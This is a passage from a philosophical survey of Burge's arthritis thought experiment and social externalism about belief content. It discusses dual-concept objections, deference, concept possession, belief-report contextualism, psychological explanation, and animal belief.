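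Burge's opponents need this next step, but it does not follow from the first. Kripke described a man who has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman and does not know that they are the same person. The man has two ways of thinking of one person. Similarly, the patient could have two concepts that both apply only to arthritis.

Frances (2016), in *The Dual Concepts Objection to Content Externalism*, sets out a related argument, which he attributes in various forms to Loar, Segal, Bach and others, and then rejects. A teenager called Alf picks up the word "arthritis" in the usual way and says "Uncle Bob had arthritis". He has never thought about whether arthritis has anything to do with joints. Later he goes to medical school, learns what arthritis is, and wrongly decides that the word has two meanings, as "bank" does. He now says "Uncle Bob had arthritis" when he remembers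 his childhood and "Uncle Bob didn't have arthritis" when he thinks about his course. The argument goes as follows:

1. At medical school, Alf has two concepts that he expresses by "arthritis". If he had only one, he would be irrational to say both things.
2. The concept he learned on his course is the concept of arthritis.
3. The concept he uses when he remembers his childhood is the one he had as a teenager.
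4. As a teenager, he had no other way of acquiring the concept of arthritis.
5. So as a teenager he had no de dicto beliefs about arthritis.

The argument implies that if Alf could have become confused in this way, he never had the concept, whether or not he goes to medical school. The same would be true of people who use the word without knowing its definition, and Frances guesses that there are hundreds of millions of them.

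Frances objects to the argument by applying it to gold. Most people know little chemistry. If a physicist told them that the pure element with atomic number 79 is called "gold" and is almost white, they might conclude that there are two substances called "gold". By the same reasoning, almost nobody before modern chemistry could have believed that gold is valuable. People obviously did believe this, so at least one premise must be false of gold, and Frances sees no good reason to think that the premises are all true of arthritis.

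He thinks the argument uses "concept" in two senses. If a concept is everything a person associates with a word, Alf has two concepts at medical school. But then there is no single concept of arthritis that everyone has to share, since each person associates slightly different things with the word, and Alf's own associations have probably changed since childhood. If a concept is only what the word contributes to the truth or falsity of what Alf believes, both of his uses of the word may contribute the same thing without his realising it.

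A defender of the argument might say that "arthritis" is an abbreviation for its definition, so nobody can use the word competently without knowing the definition. Frances replies that very few words are such abbreviations, and that "arthritis" is one only in the philosophers' story. Even if he is wrong about "arthritis", the argument would not apply to words such as "movie" or "democracy".

If Frances is right, Alf believed that his uncle had arthritis. But Loar never denied that the patient, too, had beliefs about arthritis. Frances says that some of the philosophers he lists use the argument only to show that beliefs have another kind of content, and he does not try to answer them.

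### Stating the person's own concept

Anyone who thinks that the patient has a concept of his own should be able to say what it is. Loar thought that ordinary language has no expressions designed for this, and that we understand other people by imagining how things seem to them. Pitt finds this very implausible, because if the patient is thinking something definite, we should be able to construct a that-clause that expresses it.

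Public words may be enough to show the person's own concept. Burge would keep the usual report and add that the patient thinks arthritis can occur outside the joints. Biro (1992) similarly says in *In defence of social content* that unusual cases need more complex that-clauses.

Buckley argues that a person's own understanding of a word may depend on public concepts. We can say what the patient's thinking has in common in the actual and imagined communities because both use "thigh", "old" and "aunt" in the same way. If they used all of these words differently, we could only say that in both communities he thinks "old" people get "arthritis" in the "thigh", which would tell us almost nothing. This shows that we need words we share with a person to describe how he thinks, but he might still be able to think that way without them.

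Segal prefers to invent words. In his example, Sonia knows English blackbirds and then sees brown birds in Australia that people there also call "blackbirds". The brown birds are females of the same species, but she thinks they belong to another family. She accepts "Blackbirds typically have brown feathers" in Australia and denies it in England. Segal would use one invented word for her Australian concept and another for her English one. He notes that people already do something like this when they put on an accent, make air quotes, or say "Australian blackbirds".

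This view may require a new word for every disagreement. Davies suggests that we could see the difference between the patient and his doctor by giving each of them syringes of cortisone. The doctor would inject only the patient's ankles, while the patient would also inject his thigh. But two doctors who disagree about whether a swollen ankle is arthritic or sprained would also inject different places, and nobody would say that they had different concepts of arthritis. If a concept depends on everything a person would infer or do, any two people who disagree will have somewhat different concepts.

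Segal accepts that people's concepts vary a great deal, but thinks we can usually ignore this. In his view, a report is true if what the reporter says is similar enough, by the standards of the conversation, to what the believer thinks. He compares psychologists who use ordinary reports to astronomers who treat the planets as spheres. This answers Sawyer's worry that, if concepts vary this much, we could no longer generalise about people who believe they have arthritis. But we can use this standard only to decide when to ignore a difference between two people, not to find out whether they differ in concept or merely in opinion.

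Segal has a better test of which concept a person has, and he applies it to Burge's man who doubts that sofas are furniture. He asks what the man would say about a long upholstered seat made purely for sitting on. If the man said it was not a sofa, his concept would exclude ordinary sofas. If he said it was a very unusual kind of sofa, his concept would cover both the furniture and the religious objects or works of art that he thinks sofas are. Either way, his concept would not apply to sofas alone.

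In the arthritis case, the two doctors would agree on whether the swollen ankle was arthritic if they knew everything about it, so they have the same concept and different opinions. The patient could know everything about his thigh, including that the inflammation is in a muscle, and still call the inflammation arthritis. This suggests that his concept is wider, but we don't have to treat every disagreement as a difference of concept. He may not be able to say whether every ailment we could describe is arthritis, but people are also unsure how to apply many ordinary words.

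But the patient will change his answer as soon as his doctor tells him that arthritis occurs only in joints. Segal says that the man with the theory about sofas does not defer to experts about what his word applies to, and counts this as a reason to think that experts do not determine his concept. Segal also says that the patient accepts correction immediately. By the same reasoning, this should be a reason to think that the patient had the public concept all along.

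## The views that turn on partial grasp or on the reporter's purpose

Burge says that the patient thinks with the concept of arthritis but understands it incompletely. Kent Bach finds this unintelligible and thinks the patient has a concept of his own instead. Bach says he has "no idea what it is to understand a concept over and above possessing it" (quoted in Abath 2020, *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is*). If Bach is right, the patient either understands the concept of arthritis or has some other concept.

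Some philosophers avoid this choice by explaining how a person can have a concept without mastering it. Others think the truth of a belief report depends partly on who gives it and why. If they are right, a true report may not show which concept the patient has.

### Conditions for having a concept and for attributing it

Christopher Peacocke's book *A Study of Concepts* (1992) explains what a concept is by giving its possession condition, which states what a thinker has to be like to have mastered the concept fully. As Greenberg explains, such a thinker finds certain steps in thought "primitively compelling", which means that he sees they are right without relying on any further premise or principle. He also has to find them compelling because they are steps of that kind. For example, someone who has mastered the concept of red believes that a thing is red because it looks red to him. Mastering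 the concept of arthritis might require a person to move in the same way from "she has arthritis" to "she has an inflamed joint". Burge's patient does not find this step compelling, so he has not mastered the concept.

Peacocke accepts that Burge's patient nevertheless has beliefs about arthritis, and he adds weaker conditions for attributing a concept. He thinks that we can truly report someone's belief with the word "red" if:

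1. The person is willing to sincerely assert some sentence containing "red" or a translation of it.
2. He knows roughly what kind of thing the word stands for, such as that it is a colour word.
3. He defers to other members of his community in using it.

The patient meets the corresponding conditions for "arthritis". He says he has it in his thigh, he knows it is a disease, and he lets his doctor correct him. So on Peacocke's view the arthritis report is true, although the patient does not possess the concept in the strict sense.

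Burge's man who drinks "orangutans" fails the second condition. But Peacocke says only that the three conditions are jointly sufficient, so someone who fails one of them might still have the concept in some other way.

Greenberg objects that Peacocke does not say what mastery and deference have in common that makes each a way of having thoughts about arthritis. He also points out that Peacocke ignores deference in most of his theory. When Peacocke explains how the concepts in a belief together determine what it takes to have that belief, he assumes that the believer has mastered all of them. The patient has not mastered the concept of arthritis, so this explanation does not cover his belief about his thigh.

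In *Fully Understanding Concept Possession*, Verdejo (2018) argues that the difficulty comes from using possession conditions to define concepts. Conditions that define a concept by how well a person must understand it seem to require full understanding. The patient's partial understanding of arthritis, for example, fits tharthritis at least as well, so it cannot be what makes his concept the concept of arthritis. Verdejo still thinks that people possess countless concepts they only partly understand, and notes that Peacocke later seems to allow this. Theorists like Peacocke must then explain how possession conditions can pick out one concept when a person's understanding is partial.

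### Borrowing a concept from experts

François Recanati holds that experts' understanding can settle which concept a person has. Thuns (2020), in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, explains this idea by comparing deference with the use of words such as "I". The rule for "I" is that it refers to whoever is speaking, so it refers to different people when different people use it. Philosophers call the rule the word's character and what the rule yields on an occasion of use its content. Recanati thinks that someone who defers to an expert also follows a rule, roughly "whatever the expert means by this word". He writes the deferential concept as Rₓ(σ), where σ is the word and x is the expert. Its content is the content σ has for x.

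For example, a pupil hears from his teacher that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. The pupil may have little idea what a synecdoche is, but he can still believe this, because his concept gets its content from someone who does know.

If the patient has a deferential concept of arthritis, the arthritis report is true. The rule "whatever doctors mean by this word" gives him the concept of arthritis in the actual community and the concept of tharthritis in the imagined one. Recanati's account fits both Burge's claim that the two beliefs differ and Loar's claim that something about how the patient thinks stays the same. But we learn very little about the patient from knowing that he follows this rule. Somebody who knew only that arthritis is a disease could follow it too, and he would have no reason to rub ointment on his thigh. To explain why the patient does that, we still have to describe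 his conception of arthritis.

Andrew Woodfield raised a different objection, which Thuns sets out. Suppose the teacher has confused synecdoche with metonymy, a broader class of figures of speech. The pupil repeats to a linguist that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. The linguist says that it contains very few, and the pupil accepts this. If the pupil borrowed his teacher's concept, he was talking about metonymies, and the linguist did not contradict him. If he then borrowed the linguist's concept, he did not change his mind. But it seems obvious that the two disagreed about synecdoches and that the linguist persuaded him.

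Thuns answers Woodfield with a distinction between semantic and epistemic deference that he takes from De Brabanter and colleagues (2005). The pupil defers epistemically to his teacher and then to the linguist, because he believes what each of them says about Cicero. But throughout the conversation he means by "synecdoche" whatever experts in rhetoric mean by it. Similarly, suppose a patient's doctor is good at recognising arthritis but has many false beliefs about what it is. The patient believes his diagnosis, but when she tells her friends about her arthritis, she means the disease that modern medicine calls "arthritis", not whatever her doctor means by the word. If this is right, Burge's patient can believe his doctor when he says that arthritis can't occur in the thigh, without having relied on that doctor for the meaning of "arthritis".

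Recanati also requires a chain of deference to end with someone who uses the word without deferring. Woodfield imagines a religious sect whose members believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened". Neither the members nor their guru understands this expression. Recanati would say that their sentence has no definite content, because everyone defers, which leaves nobody to supply a meaning.

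The requirement seems reasonable for the sect but not for medicine. Woodfield points out that scientists working on a disease may defer to one another on different matters, so that the chain never ends with someone who doesn't defer. Thuns argues that Recanati could keep his requirement only by letting speakers defer to idealised future experts, and finds this unacceptable. Such deference would seem to make what the patient means by "arthritis" today depend on what an ideal medical profession would eventually say.

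Wikforss (2017), in *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts*, separates two claims people make when they say that someone incompletely understands a concept. The metasemantic claim is that a person can have a concept without being fully competent in using it, because he defers to other speakers or to the world. The epistemic claim is that a person can have a concept without being able to explain it properly. She finds the epistemic claim plausible. Most of us could not satisfactorily define a game, for instance, but we have no trouble thinking about games.

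She first objects that defenders of the metasemantic claim still have to explain how deference gives someone a concept. Recanati's formula states what content the patient gets from the doctors, but it does not explain why relying on them affects what he thinks as well as what his words mean. She also thinks the claim conflicts with the idea that a person's concepts capture how things seem to him. The patient's worry about his thigh made sense to him, so if his concept applies by definition only to joints, we need something besides the concept to describe his point of view.

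The epistemic claim covers only part of the patient's mistake. He explains arthritis badly, but he also applies the word to a condition in his thigh, which looks like a mistake in using the word. Someone who accepts only the epistemic claim could say, as Wikforss suggested in her earlier work, that he has the public concept because he usually applies the word correctly. They could instead treat his belief about thighs as an unusual theory. If neither answer is convincing, the patient probably has a concept of his own.

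### Concepts that nobody has mastered

Greenberg thinks that deference cannot be the whole explanation, because people also seem to have concepts that nobody has mastered. When Newton developed the calculus, he had many correct thoughts about the limits of particular series. But he was confused when he tried to explain what a limit is, and arguably nobody at the time fully grasped the concept, so he had no expert to defer to. People who had beliefs about gold before modern chemistry, whom Frances also mentions, may be another example.

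In some of Greenberg's other cases, experts have mastered the concept but the thinker does not defer to them. We might say that a judge who wrote before lawyers knew any economics reasoned that a precaution is worth taking if its expected utility exceeds its cost. He had never heard of expected utility and did not know there was anyone to consult. Similarly, a woman who mastered a difficult concept at school may have forgotten part of it without noticing. She will not defer to anybody, because she thinks she still understands it.

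Greenberg describes several views about who must have mastered a concept before someone can think with it. The most demanding view requires the thinker himself to have mastered it. Many philosophers now allow him to defer to other people instead, provided that at least some of them have mastered it individually. One could also require only that they have mastered it collectively. The most lenient view doesn't require anyone to have mastered it, and Newton's thoughts about limits support this view.

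An opponent can say that we are speaking loosely when we report Newton's or the judge's thoughts this way. Greenberg replies that philosophers have no good reason to reinterpret these reports while taking the report about Burge's patient literally. They usually treat the reports differently because they think that a person has a concept only if he is disposed to use it correctly, and that deference can make up for lacking this disposition. Greenberg tries to show that deference cannot do this.

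Suppose you can recognise jazz and I cannot, but I would change how I use the word if I noticed that you used it differently. This deference does not reliably give me the disposition to recognise jazz. You may be out of the room when I hear some music, or you may have no opinion about it. You may also be tired and get it wrong, and then I will copy your mistake. Even if you are always right, you can correct only what I say aloud, and most of my thoughts about jazz are silent.

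Peacocke seems to hold instead that deferring is another way of having a concept. But if we can add deference to a theory merely because it fits our judgements about the patient, Greenberg sees no reason not to add something else to fit our judgements about Newton.

He proposes that to have a concept is, at least in part, to be responsible to its standards. A person may be subject to a standard without being disposed to meet it, as someone who keeps making illegal moves may still be subject to the rules of chess. Deferring to experts is one way to become subject to a concept's standards, and taking part in an activity may be another. On this view the arthritis report is true because the patient is responsible to a standard on which only joint ailments count as arthritis, even though he violates it when he says he has arthritis in his thigh.

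Greenberg adds that a person who moves the pieces at random may not be subject to the rules of chess. Some disposition toward following the rules may be necessary. The patient has one, but the man who says he drinks "orangutans" may not. This leaves the cases in between unclear, and Greenberg only sketches the view.

Greenberg's argument against relying on deference seems strong, but it is less clear that the patient's responsibilities determine what the patient thinks. Tim Crane, who says that the patient has the concept of tharthritis, could agree that anyone who speaks English ought to use "arthritis" as doctors do. The patient would then have broken a rule about how to speak, but his thought about his thigh could still be true. Greenberg needs to show that the same standard applies to what the patient thinks, and the comparison with chess does not show this.

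Abath tries to answer Bach without using the idea of incompletely understanding a concept. He suggests that having the concept of arthritis is knowing what arthritis is. We naturally say that someone knows in part what arthritis is, although it would be odd to say that she knows in part that Martin Scorsese directed *Taxi Driver*. Burge's patient can give several true answers and one false one when asked what arthritis is. So he knows in part what it is, and someone who doesn't make his mistake knows it better.

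On Abath's view, the patient has the concept of arthritis, and the report of his belief can be true. But if people can know what arthritis is to different degrees, it is hard to say how many false answers the patient could give before we should stop attributing the concept to him. The answer may depend on why we are reporting his belief, and Greenberg's judge may be an example. A historian of economics who wants to know when people first understood expected utility should hesitate to say that the judge had the concept, but a lawyer who wants to know why the judge ruled as he did may have no reason to.

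### Similarity to the reporter's own belief

Stephen Stich holds that every belief report is partly about the reporter. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book, he describes someone who says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury". The speaker claims that Andrea has a belief, and acts out an assertion to show which belief it is. If the speaker had made that assertion sincerely, one of his own beliefs would have played the main part in causing it. He is saying that Andrea has a belief similar to that one.

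Stich rejects the requirement that Andrea's belief have the same content as the speaker's because of cases such as Mrs T, an old woman who is gradually losing her memory. Before her illness, she clearly believed that President McKinley was assassinated. In the end she still says so, but she has forgotten almost everything that connected this belief with the rest of what she knew. Most people then say that she no longer believes it. Yet her belief became less like ours gradually, and she did not stop believing it at any particular moment.

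Stich compares beliefs in three main respects. Two beliefs may have similar causes and effects, including the inferences and actions they would lead to. They may belong to similar networks of other beliefs. They may also be about the same things, and here Stich treats the community's usage, which Burge points to, as one of several factors that can determine what a word refers to. The context determines which respect matters most and how similar the beliefs have to be. In the same way, someone might say that the Soviet Union was more like Canada than Cuba when discussing climate and the opposite when discussing politics.

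So we may judge Mrs T differently in another situation. Stich imagines that she sees her husband wired to a chair, apparently screaming from electric shocks. The experimenters tell her that she can stop the shocks by pressing the red button if McKinley was assassinated, or the green button if he was not. Mrs T rushes to the red button. Stich finds it almost impossible not to say that she does this because she believes that McKinley was assassinated. We now care about how her belief leads her to act, and it does so just as ours would, so her lack of other beliefs about McKinley no longer matters much.

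The case shows how easily the purpose of a report can change what we are willing to say, but it is weaker evidence that the report becomes true. One could explain what Mrs T does by saying that she still takes the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" to be true and can use it in simple reasoning without understanding much of it. Pitt's example of the woman who praises diamonds for their "faucets" also showed that a report can sound natural and be false. Stich, who doubts whether there are any beliefs, is trying to describe how people ordinarily think about belief, so our intuitions are good evidence for his purpose. They do not settle whether Mrs T believes the same thing in both situations.

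Stich's closest case to Burge's involves "chicory" and "endive", which British and American speakers use differently. An Englishman and an American may both say "Chicory is bitter" and be talking about different plants. If we care about which plant the Englishman means, an American should report that the Englishman believes endive is bitter. But if the Englishman is on a quiz show where his exact words matter, this report would be inappropriate.

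Stich's account makes the arthritis report about Burge's patient true in most ordinary conversations. If the community's usage determines what his word refers to, his belief is about the same disease as ours. He would also do many of the things we would do if we thought we had arthritis somewhere. These similarities are enough to make the report true when his wife tells a friend that he is worried about his arthritis spreading. But if a surgeon wants to know whether the patient thinks he has an inflamed joint near his thigh, the answer that he believes he has arthritis there may be badly misleading. In that context, the similarity may not be close enough for the report to be true. "He believes that he has tharthritis in his thigh" could then be a better report, if the surgeon knew what the invented word meant.

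If this is right, Burge's question about the two communities has no single answer. The man's beliefs in the two communities are alike in how they affect what he does, but differ in what they are about. Whether to call them the same belief depends on which of these we care about. Burge could reply that Stich has explained only when it is useful to say that two people believe the same thing. An exact report and a loose one may both be useful, and Burge has already distinguished a misleading report about the man who drinks "orangutans" from a false one.

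Stich also gives a case in which relying on someone else for a word does not determine what a belief is about. A Soviet agent called Boris Nogoodnik kills an American spy and plants clues to incriminate an émigré with the same name. The dying spy, who knows the agent and has never heard of the émigré, whispers "Boris Nogoodnik did it" to an FBI man, who follows the clues to the émigré's house. The FBI man got the name from someone who was talking about the agent, but it seems clear that he believes the émigré did it, because his other beliefs count for more than where he got the name.

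If a report compares another person's belief with one of our own, we might seem unable to report thoughts we could not have ourselves. Stich considers future scientists who hold a theory we cannot understand. It seems natural to report what they believe by repeating the sentence they would use. Stich's explanation is that when we imagine asserting the sentence, we imagine having learned and accepted their theory, and the belief we would then have would be similar to theirs.

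This explains why the sentence seems appropriate, but a reporter who only repeats it does not know what he has reported. He could predict little more than that the scientists would assent to it. The doctor is in a much better position when she reports the patient's belief. She knows that arthritis occurs only in joints, but she can easily imagine using the word more widely and work out what she would then conclude about a sore thigh. So she can understand her own report, even though she could not hold the belief herself without giving up some of what she knows.

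### The reporter's commitments and the believer's

Robert Brandom gives the reporter a different role. He thinks that when we talk to people, we keep track of what each of them takes to follow from what they say. He calls this scorekeeping and compares it to keeping a separate book for each speaker. *Belief ascriptions and social externalism* (Loeffler 2013) explains how Brandom uses scorekeeping to distinguish two ways of reporting the same belief.

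Suppose Jones believes that water quenches thirst but does not know that water is H₂O. Anyone who accepts that water quenches thirst is committed to accepting that H₂O does, so Jones has this commitment, though he does not acknowledge it. On Brandom's view, if we report de dicto that Jones believes that water quenches thirst, a listener who knows about Jones's ignorance will take "water" as Jones understands it and will not expect him to say anything about H₂O. If we report de re that Jones believes of water that it quenches thirst, the listener will interpret "water" in light of the listener's own commitments and can infer that Jones's belief is about H₂O. Brandom thinks the two reports give the same content from two points of view.

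On this view the patient has the public concept of arthritis, and the arthritis report is true. He and his doctor both believe that arthritis affects the joints, and their beliefs have the same content although they understand the word differently. But if we know about the patient's mistake, the word "arthritis" in a de dicto report also conveys his conception, on which arthritis can affect the joints or the thighs, whereas a de re report would convey ours.

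Loeffler finds that this offers a reply to Burge. Many philosophers worry that if the patient's belief depends on how his neighbours use a word, it cannot explain his behaviour, since he behaves the same way in both communities until the doctor answers him. Brandom can agree with Burge that the content of the belief depends on the community, and add that a de dicto report also describes what the patient is disposed to infer, and that these dispositions help cause his behaviour. The worry would arise only for people who think the report leaves out the patient's own way of understanding arthritis.

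But Loeffler argues that the rest of Brandom's theory undermines this reply. According to Brandom, everyone who has read about the patient keeps score on him and interprets reports of his beliefs accordingly. So readers should take the word "arthritis" in these reports to convey the patient's mistaken understanding, and they should quickly see that Burge's argument raises no problem about explaining behaviour. In fact, most philosophers who have discussed the argument, including many who reject it, take the word to have its usual meaning, and a great many of them have thought the problem serious.

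Loeffler thinks Brandom cannot reply that philosophers are wrong about how they themselves interpret belief reports. Brandom says that people know what they take themselves to be committed to, and he holds them responsible for the commitments they acknowledge. It would be hard to hold them responsible if they were usually mistaken about those commitments.

This is a good objection if philosophers interpret reports as other people do. But they have read the story with Burge's argument in mind, and may understand "arthritis" differently than the patient's friends do.

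Loeffler also argues that the contrast between de re and de dicto reports does not let people tell each other how their understanding of a word differs, as Brandom wants it to. Suppose the patient's wife tells a friend that he believes he has arthritis in his ankles. A friend who already knows about his mistake may keep it in mind, but one who doesn't will not learn of it from the word "arthritis" or from the de re version of the report. To inform that friend, his wife will have to say that he thinks arthritis can occur outside the joints.

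## Which reports explain behaviour, in people and in animals

Burge's patient and his counterpart in the imagined community rub their thighs, take aspirin and see their doctors in exactly the same way. On Burge's view, we have to explain their behaviour by different beliefs, because only the patient thinks he has arthritis. Many of Burge's opponents conclude instead that whatever explains the patient's behaviour must be something he shares with his counterpart, which rules out the concept of arthritis.

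### The argument from duplicates

Stich put the argument in a general form in *Autonomous psychology and the belief/desire thesis* (1978):

1. Psychologists should explain what a person does only by states that he would share with anyone who was physically exactly like him at the time.
2. Two people can be physically exactly alike and still differ in what they believe, as we ordinarily report beliefs.
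3. So psychologists should not explain what people do by beliefs as we ordinarily report them.

Stich calls the first premise the principle of psychological autonomy. He supports the second with his own belief that Eisenhower, whose hand he almost shook in 1956, played golf. An exact duplicate of Stich in a distant part of the universe would express his belief in the same words, but it would be about a different statesman, so it could be false even if Stich's was true.

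In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (2011), which he wrote a little over ten years after the original paper, Stich says he offered little support for the principle because he thought it obvious and widely shared. Some critics denied that psychologists have to restrict themselves to what duplicates share. Others, including Loar, denied that in ordinary explanations we always treat beliefs with different truth conditions as having different contents. Stich thought both objections raised serious issues. In 1983 he had concluded that what people believe, as we ordinarily report it, has no place in scientific psychology. By the mid-1990s he considered this an open question, though he never clearly explained why he had changed his mind.

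Jerry Fodor tried to give the principle the support it lacked. He calls every particle in the universe an H-particle when a certain dime is heads up, and a T-particle when the dime is tails up. Fodor can change every particle from one kind to the other by turning over the dime, but no physicist should care, because this makes no difference to what any particle can cause. He thinks that scientists classify things by what they can cause. In his view, psychologists who attributed different mental states to duplicates would be making the same mistake as a physicist who took H-particles seriously.

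Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, replies that the only trouble with H-particles is that they explain nothing new. Scientists often classify things by their history or surroundings. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rock by how each formed. If animals exactly like pterodactyls evolved again from different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species. Fodor also worried that a difference in surroundings could affect a person's mind only by affecting his body, and duplicates have identical bodies. Burge agrees that surroundings act on a person only through his body, but claims that they help determine how we should classify the person's states, which doesn't require any mysterious causes.

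Egan also questions whether duplicates must behave in the same way. She imagines a company that builds two identical answering machines. It designed the first for single people, and callers hear "I love you. Please leave a message." It sells the second to the Isle of View Hotel, where callers hear "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The machines make the same sounds, but a linguist would say they produce different messages. So the patient and his counterpart might also be doing different things when they make the same noises to their doctors. But this does not yet help Burge, since the difference between the messages comes from where the machines are, not from any difference inside them. To show that the two men differ in mind, someone would have to argue that a mental difference explains the difference in what they do better than their surroundings do.

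Davis (1987), in *Individualism and Theories of Action*, uses the patient's behaviour to argue against Fodor. Suppose the patient rubs his thigh because he believes he has arthritis there. His counterpart also rubs his thigh but has no such belief, so that belief cannot be among the causes of the counterpart's rubbing. Davis assumes that an action with a different cause would have been a different action. On this assumption, if Fodor says that the two men perform the same action, the belief about arthritis did not cause the patient's rubbing. If he says that they perform different actions, he has to accept that two people can behave differently even when everything inside them is the same.

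This depends on a strong assumption about causes. It seems the patient could have rubbed his thigh in the same way for a slightly different reason, and we would still call it the same act. Davis's argument is stronger when he describes the patient's action by its intention. The patient takes two aspirins to relieve his arthritis, and his counterpart cannot intend to do that. But an opponent of Burge would describe the intention with the word "tharthritis" in both cases, so we would first have to settle which concept the patient has.

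### What psychologists want to explain

The argument from duplicates therefore does not show that psychologists must ignore how the patient's neighbours use words. In a 1986 paper, Burge argued that psychologists already classify mental states partly by people's surroundings. One of his reasons is that psychologists, like everyone else, describe beliefs with that-clauses, and he sees no grounds for treating these descriptions as merely convenient.

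Egan answers with an example from Loar. We find a diary with the entry "No swimming today; the water is too rough." The writer may have lived on Earth or on Putnam's distant planet, where people call a different liquid "water". We can explain why she stayed on the beach, and predict what else she will do, without knowing which planet she lived on. If we explained the two possible writers' behaviour differently, we would miss what they have in common. Similarly, someone who found the patient's diary could work out why he had given up tennis without knowing what "arthritis" meant in his community. Egan concludes that psychologists may use that-clauses to pick out mental states without classifying them the way the clauses do. People report beliefs for many purposes besides predicting behaviour, so not every feature of a report has to matter to a psychologist.

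Burge's other reason is David Marr's theory of vision, which explains how we work out the shapes of things from flat images on the retina. The visual system needs assumptions to do this. For instance, if it treats moving objects as rigid, three views of four points that do not all lie in one plane are enough to fix their arrangement in space. Burge says that, on Marr's theory, what a visual state represents depends on what normally causes it, so a person with the same eyes and brain would see different things in a world with different objects or laws of optics.

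Egan thinks Burge has mistaken Marr's way of presenting the theory for the theory itself. Marr describes visual states in terms of edges and surfaces partly to make his theory easier to understand, and partly to explain why vision works well in a world where most things are rigid. If someone moved to a world where most things bend, her visual system would keep performing the same computations. It would often get shapes wrong, but Marr's theory would still be true of it.

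Her own answer is that it depends on what a psychologist wants to explain. A psychologist who studies the mechanism behind an ability, as Marr did, will probably classify duplicates together, while one who takes people's abilities for granted and studies how they behave in a particular society probably will not.

This seems right, so both reports of the patient's belief may be useful. A psychologist who wants to know how a stiff thigh leads him to get ointment can describe him and his counterpart in the same way. A health researcher who wants to know why people with sore muscles keep going to arthritis clinics has to mention arthritis somewhere. But the researcher might mention it only in describing the clinics and their advertisements, and say that the people themselves are worried about tharthritis. So we cannot infer that the patient has the public concept just because a social explanation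 has to mention arthritis.

A psychologist who wants to describe what duplicates share also needs words for it. Stich suggests adding brackets to ordinary reports. Someone "believes that [he has arthritis in his thigh]" if he either believes that he has arthritis in his thigh or is a duplicate of someone who believes it. The patient and his counterpart then both believe that [he has arthritis in his thigh] and that [he has tharthritis in his thigh]. The brackets let us describe the shared state, but they do not help us choose between the two concepts, since both bracketed reports are true of both men.

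Stich also doubts that these bracketed beliefs are what psychologists need. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, would have believed a friend who told her there was a fat cat in the room, and Stich would believe it too if told. The same bracketed report would describe both beliefs. But Stich could also have formed his by seeing or hearing the cat, and Keller could not. A description that ignores such differences will leave out much of how each of them forms beliefs and acts on them. Stich would prefer to classify mental states by all their causes and effects, without using that-clauses.

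### Whether the patient is irrational

Some object that the arthritis report attributes nonsense to a sensible man. They assume that a concept captures how a person thinks of something, and so helps explain which of his thoughts seem to him to fit together. No rational person thinks he has an inflammation of the joints where he has no joint, so they conclude that the patient must be thinking with some other concept. Their argument doesn't involve duplicates.

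Burge's reply is that we cannot always swap synonyms in a belief report. One can also reply that the patient's mistake is ignorance, not a failure of logic. Egan describes him as someone who does not know that arthritis is a disease of the joints. Suppose a woman promises to meet a friend on Friday the 14th when the 14th is a Saturday. Anyone with a calendar can prove that she cannot keep this promise, but her reasoning is not at fault. Thinking harder would not help her, because she does not know what day the 14th falls on.

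The patient believes that he has arthritis in the middle of his thigh and that there is no joint there. He would be irrational if he also accepted that arthritis occurs only in joints, but he has never accepted that. Once his doctor tells him that it occurs only in joints, he can see the contradiction, and he gives up the belief that he has arthritis in his thigh.

The argument from rationality gives no independent reason to reject Burge's view. An opponent might say that the two cases differ because the patient doesn't know something that defines his own concept, but this counts against Burge only if nobody can have a concept he incompletely understands. The argument does show that the word "arthritis" explains little by itself, since we also need the patient's conception of the disease to see why his worry made sense to him.

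### The dog at the wrong tree

Unlike the patient, whose ignorance a doctor can easily correct, a dog has no one to correct it and cannot use a word to mean whatever the experts mean. In a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, which Davidson retells, a dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't notice, runs on to the oak, rears up and scratches at the trunk. Most people would say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. This report explains why the dog is at the wrong tree, and Malcolm uses the story to show that dogs think.

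Davidson disagrees. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog believe that the cat went up the oak, or that it went up the oldest tree in sight? If the dog has a belief, there ought to be an answer, but it is hard to think of anything the dog could do to show which. Davidson thinks only a creature with a language has thoughts as definite as this.

Davidson's more general argument starts from the claim that what a belief is about depends on the believer's other beliefs. In a similar example from Starzak and Newen's *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, believing that there is a squirrel in a tree requires believing a great deal about squirrels and trees, such as that trees are plants and that they burn. These beliefs depend on still more, so nobody can have just a few. Most of them also have to be true. Davidson asks whether people in the ancient world who called the earth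 flat were thinking about this earth, if they had no idea that it is one of several large, cool bodies going round a hot star. Since hardly anyone would credit a dog with so many beliefs, he concludes that it has none.

Burge's patient easily meets this requirement, because he is right about so much that we can see clearly what he is wrong about. Davidson's argument is also much more demanding than anything Burge says about incomplete understanding, and seems too demanding. A small child knows very little about trees, but most of us would still say she can think the cat is in one.

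Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, argues for both sides before giving his own view. In favour of animal beliefs, he points out that we explain the behaviour of dogs and people in the same way. We say that Fido scratches at the door because he thinks that his master will open it if he scratches, and that he can reach a bone if it is open. It would be surprising if such explanations worked for us but not for other animals, because we are so closely related to them.

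The opposing argument is that we cannot say what Fido believes. Suppose he sees his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and later digs at the spot. It seems wrong to say he believes there is a bone there, because he knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in a whale's collar bone. He might happily chew a plastic bone covered in soy protein, and we have no way of explaining to him that it is not a real one. If a person knew this little about bones and could not be taught more, we would not say he had the concept of a bone.

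Stich traces the difficulty to how we report beliefs. We can comfortably say what someone believes only if he shares many of our beliefs about the subject. Unlike Davidson, Stich requires only that the believer agree with us, not that the beliefs be true, and he thinks that a believer might have beliefs we cannot report. People in the distant past may also have had such beliefs, and it would be perverse to say that they believed nothing.

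### Three replies

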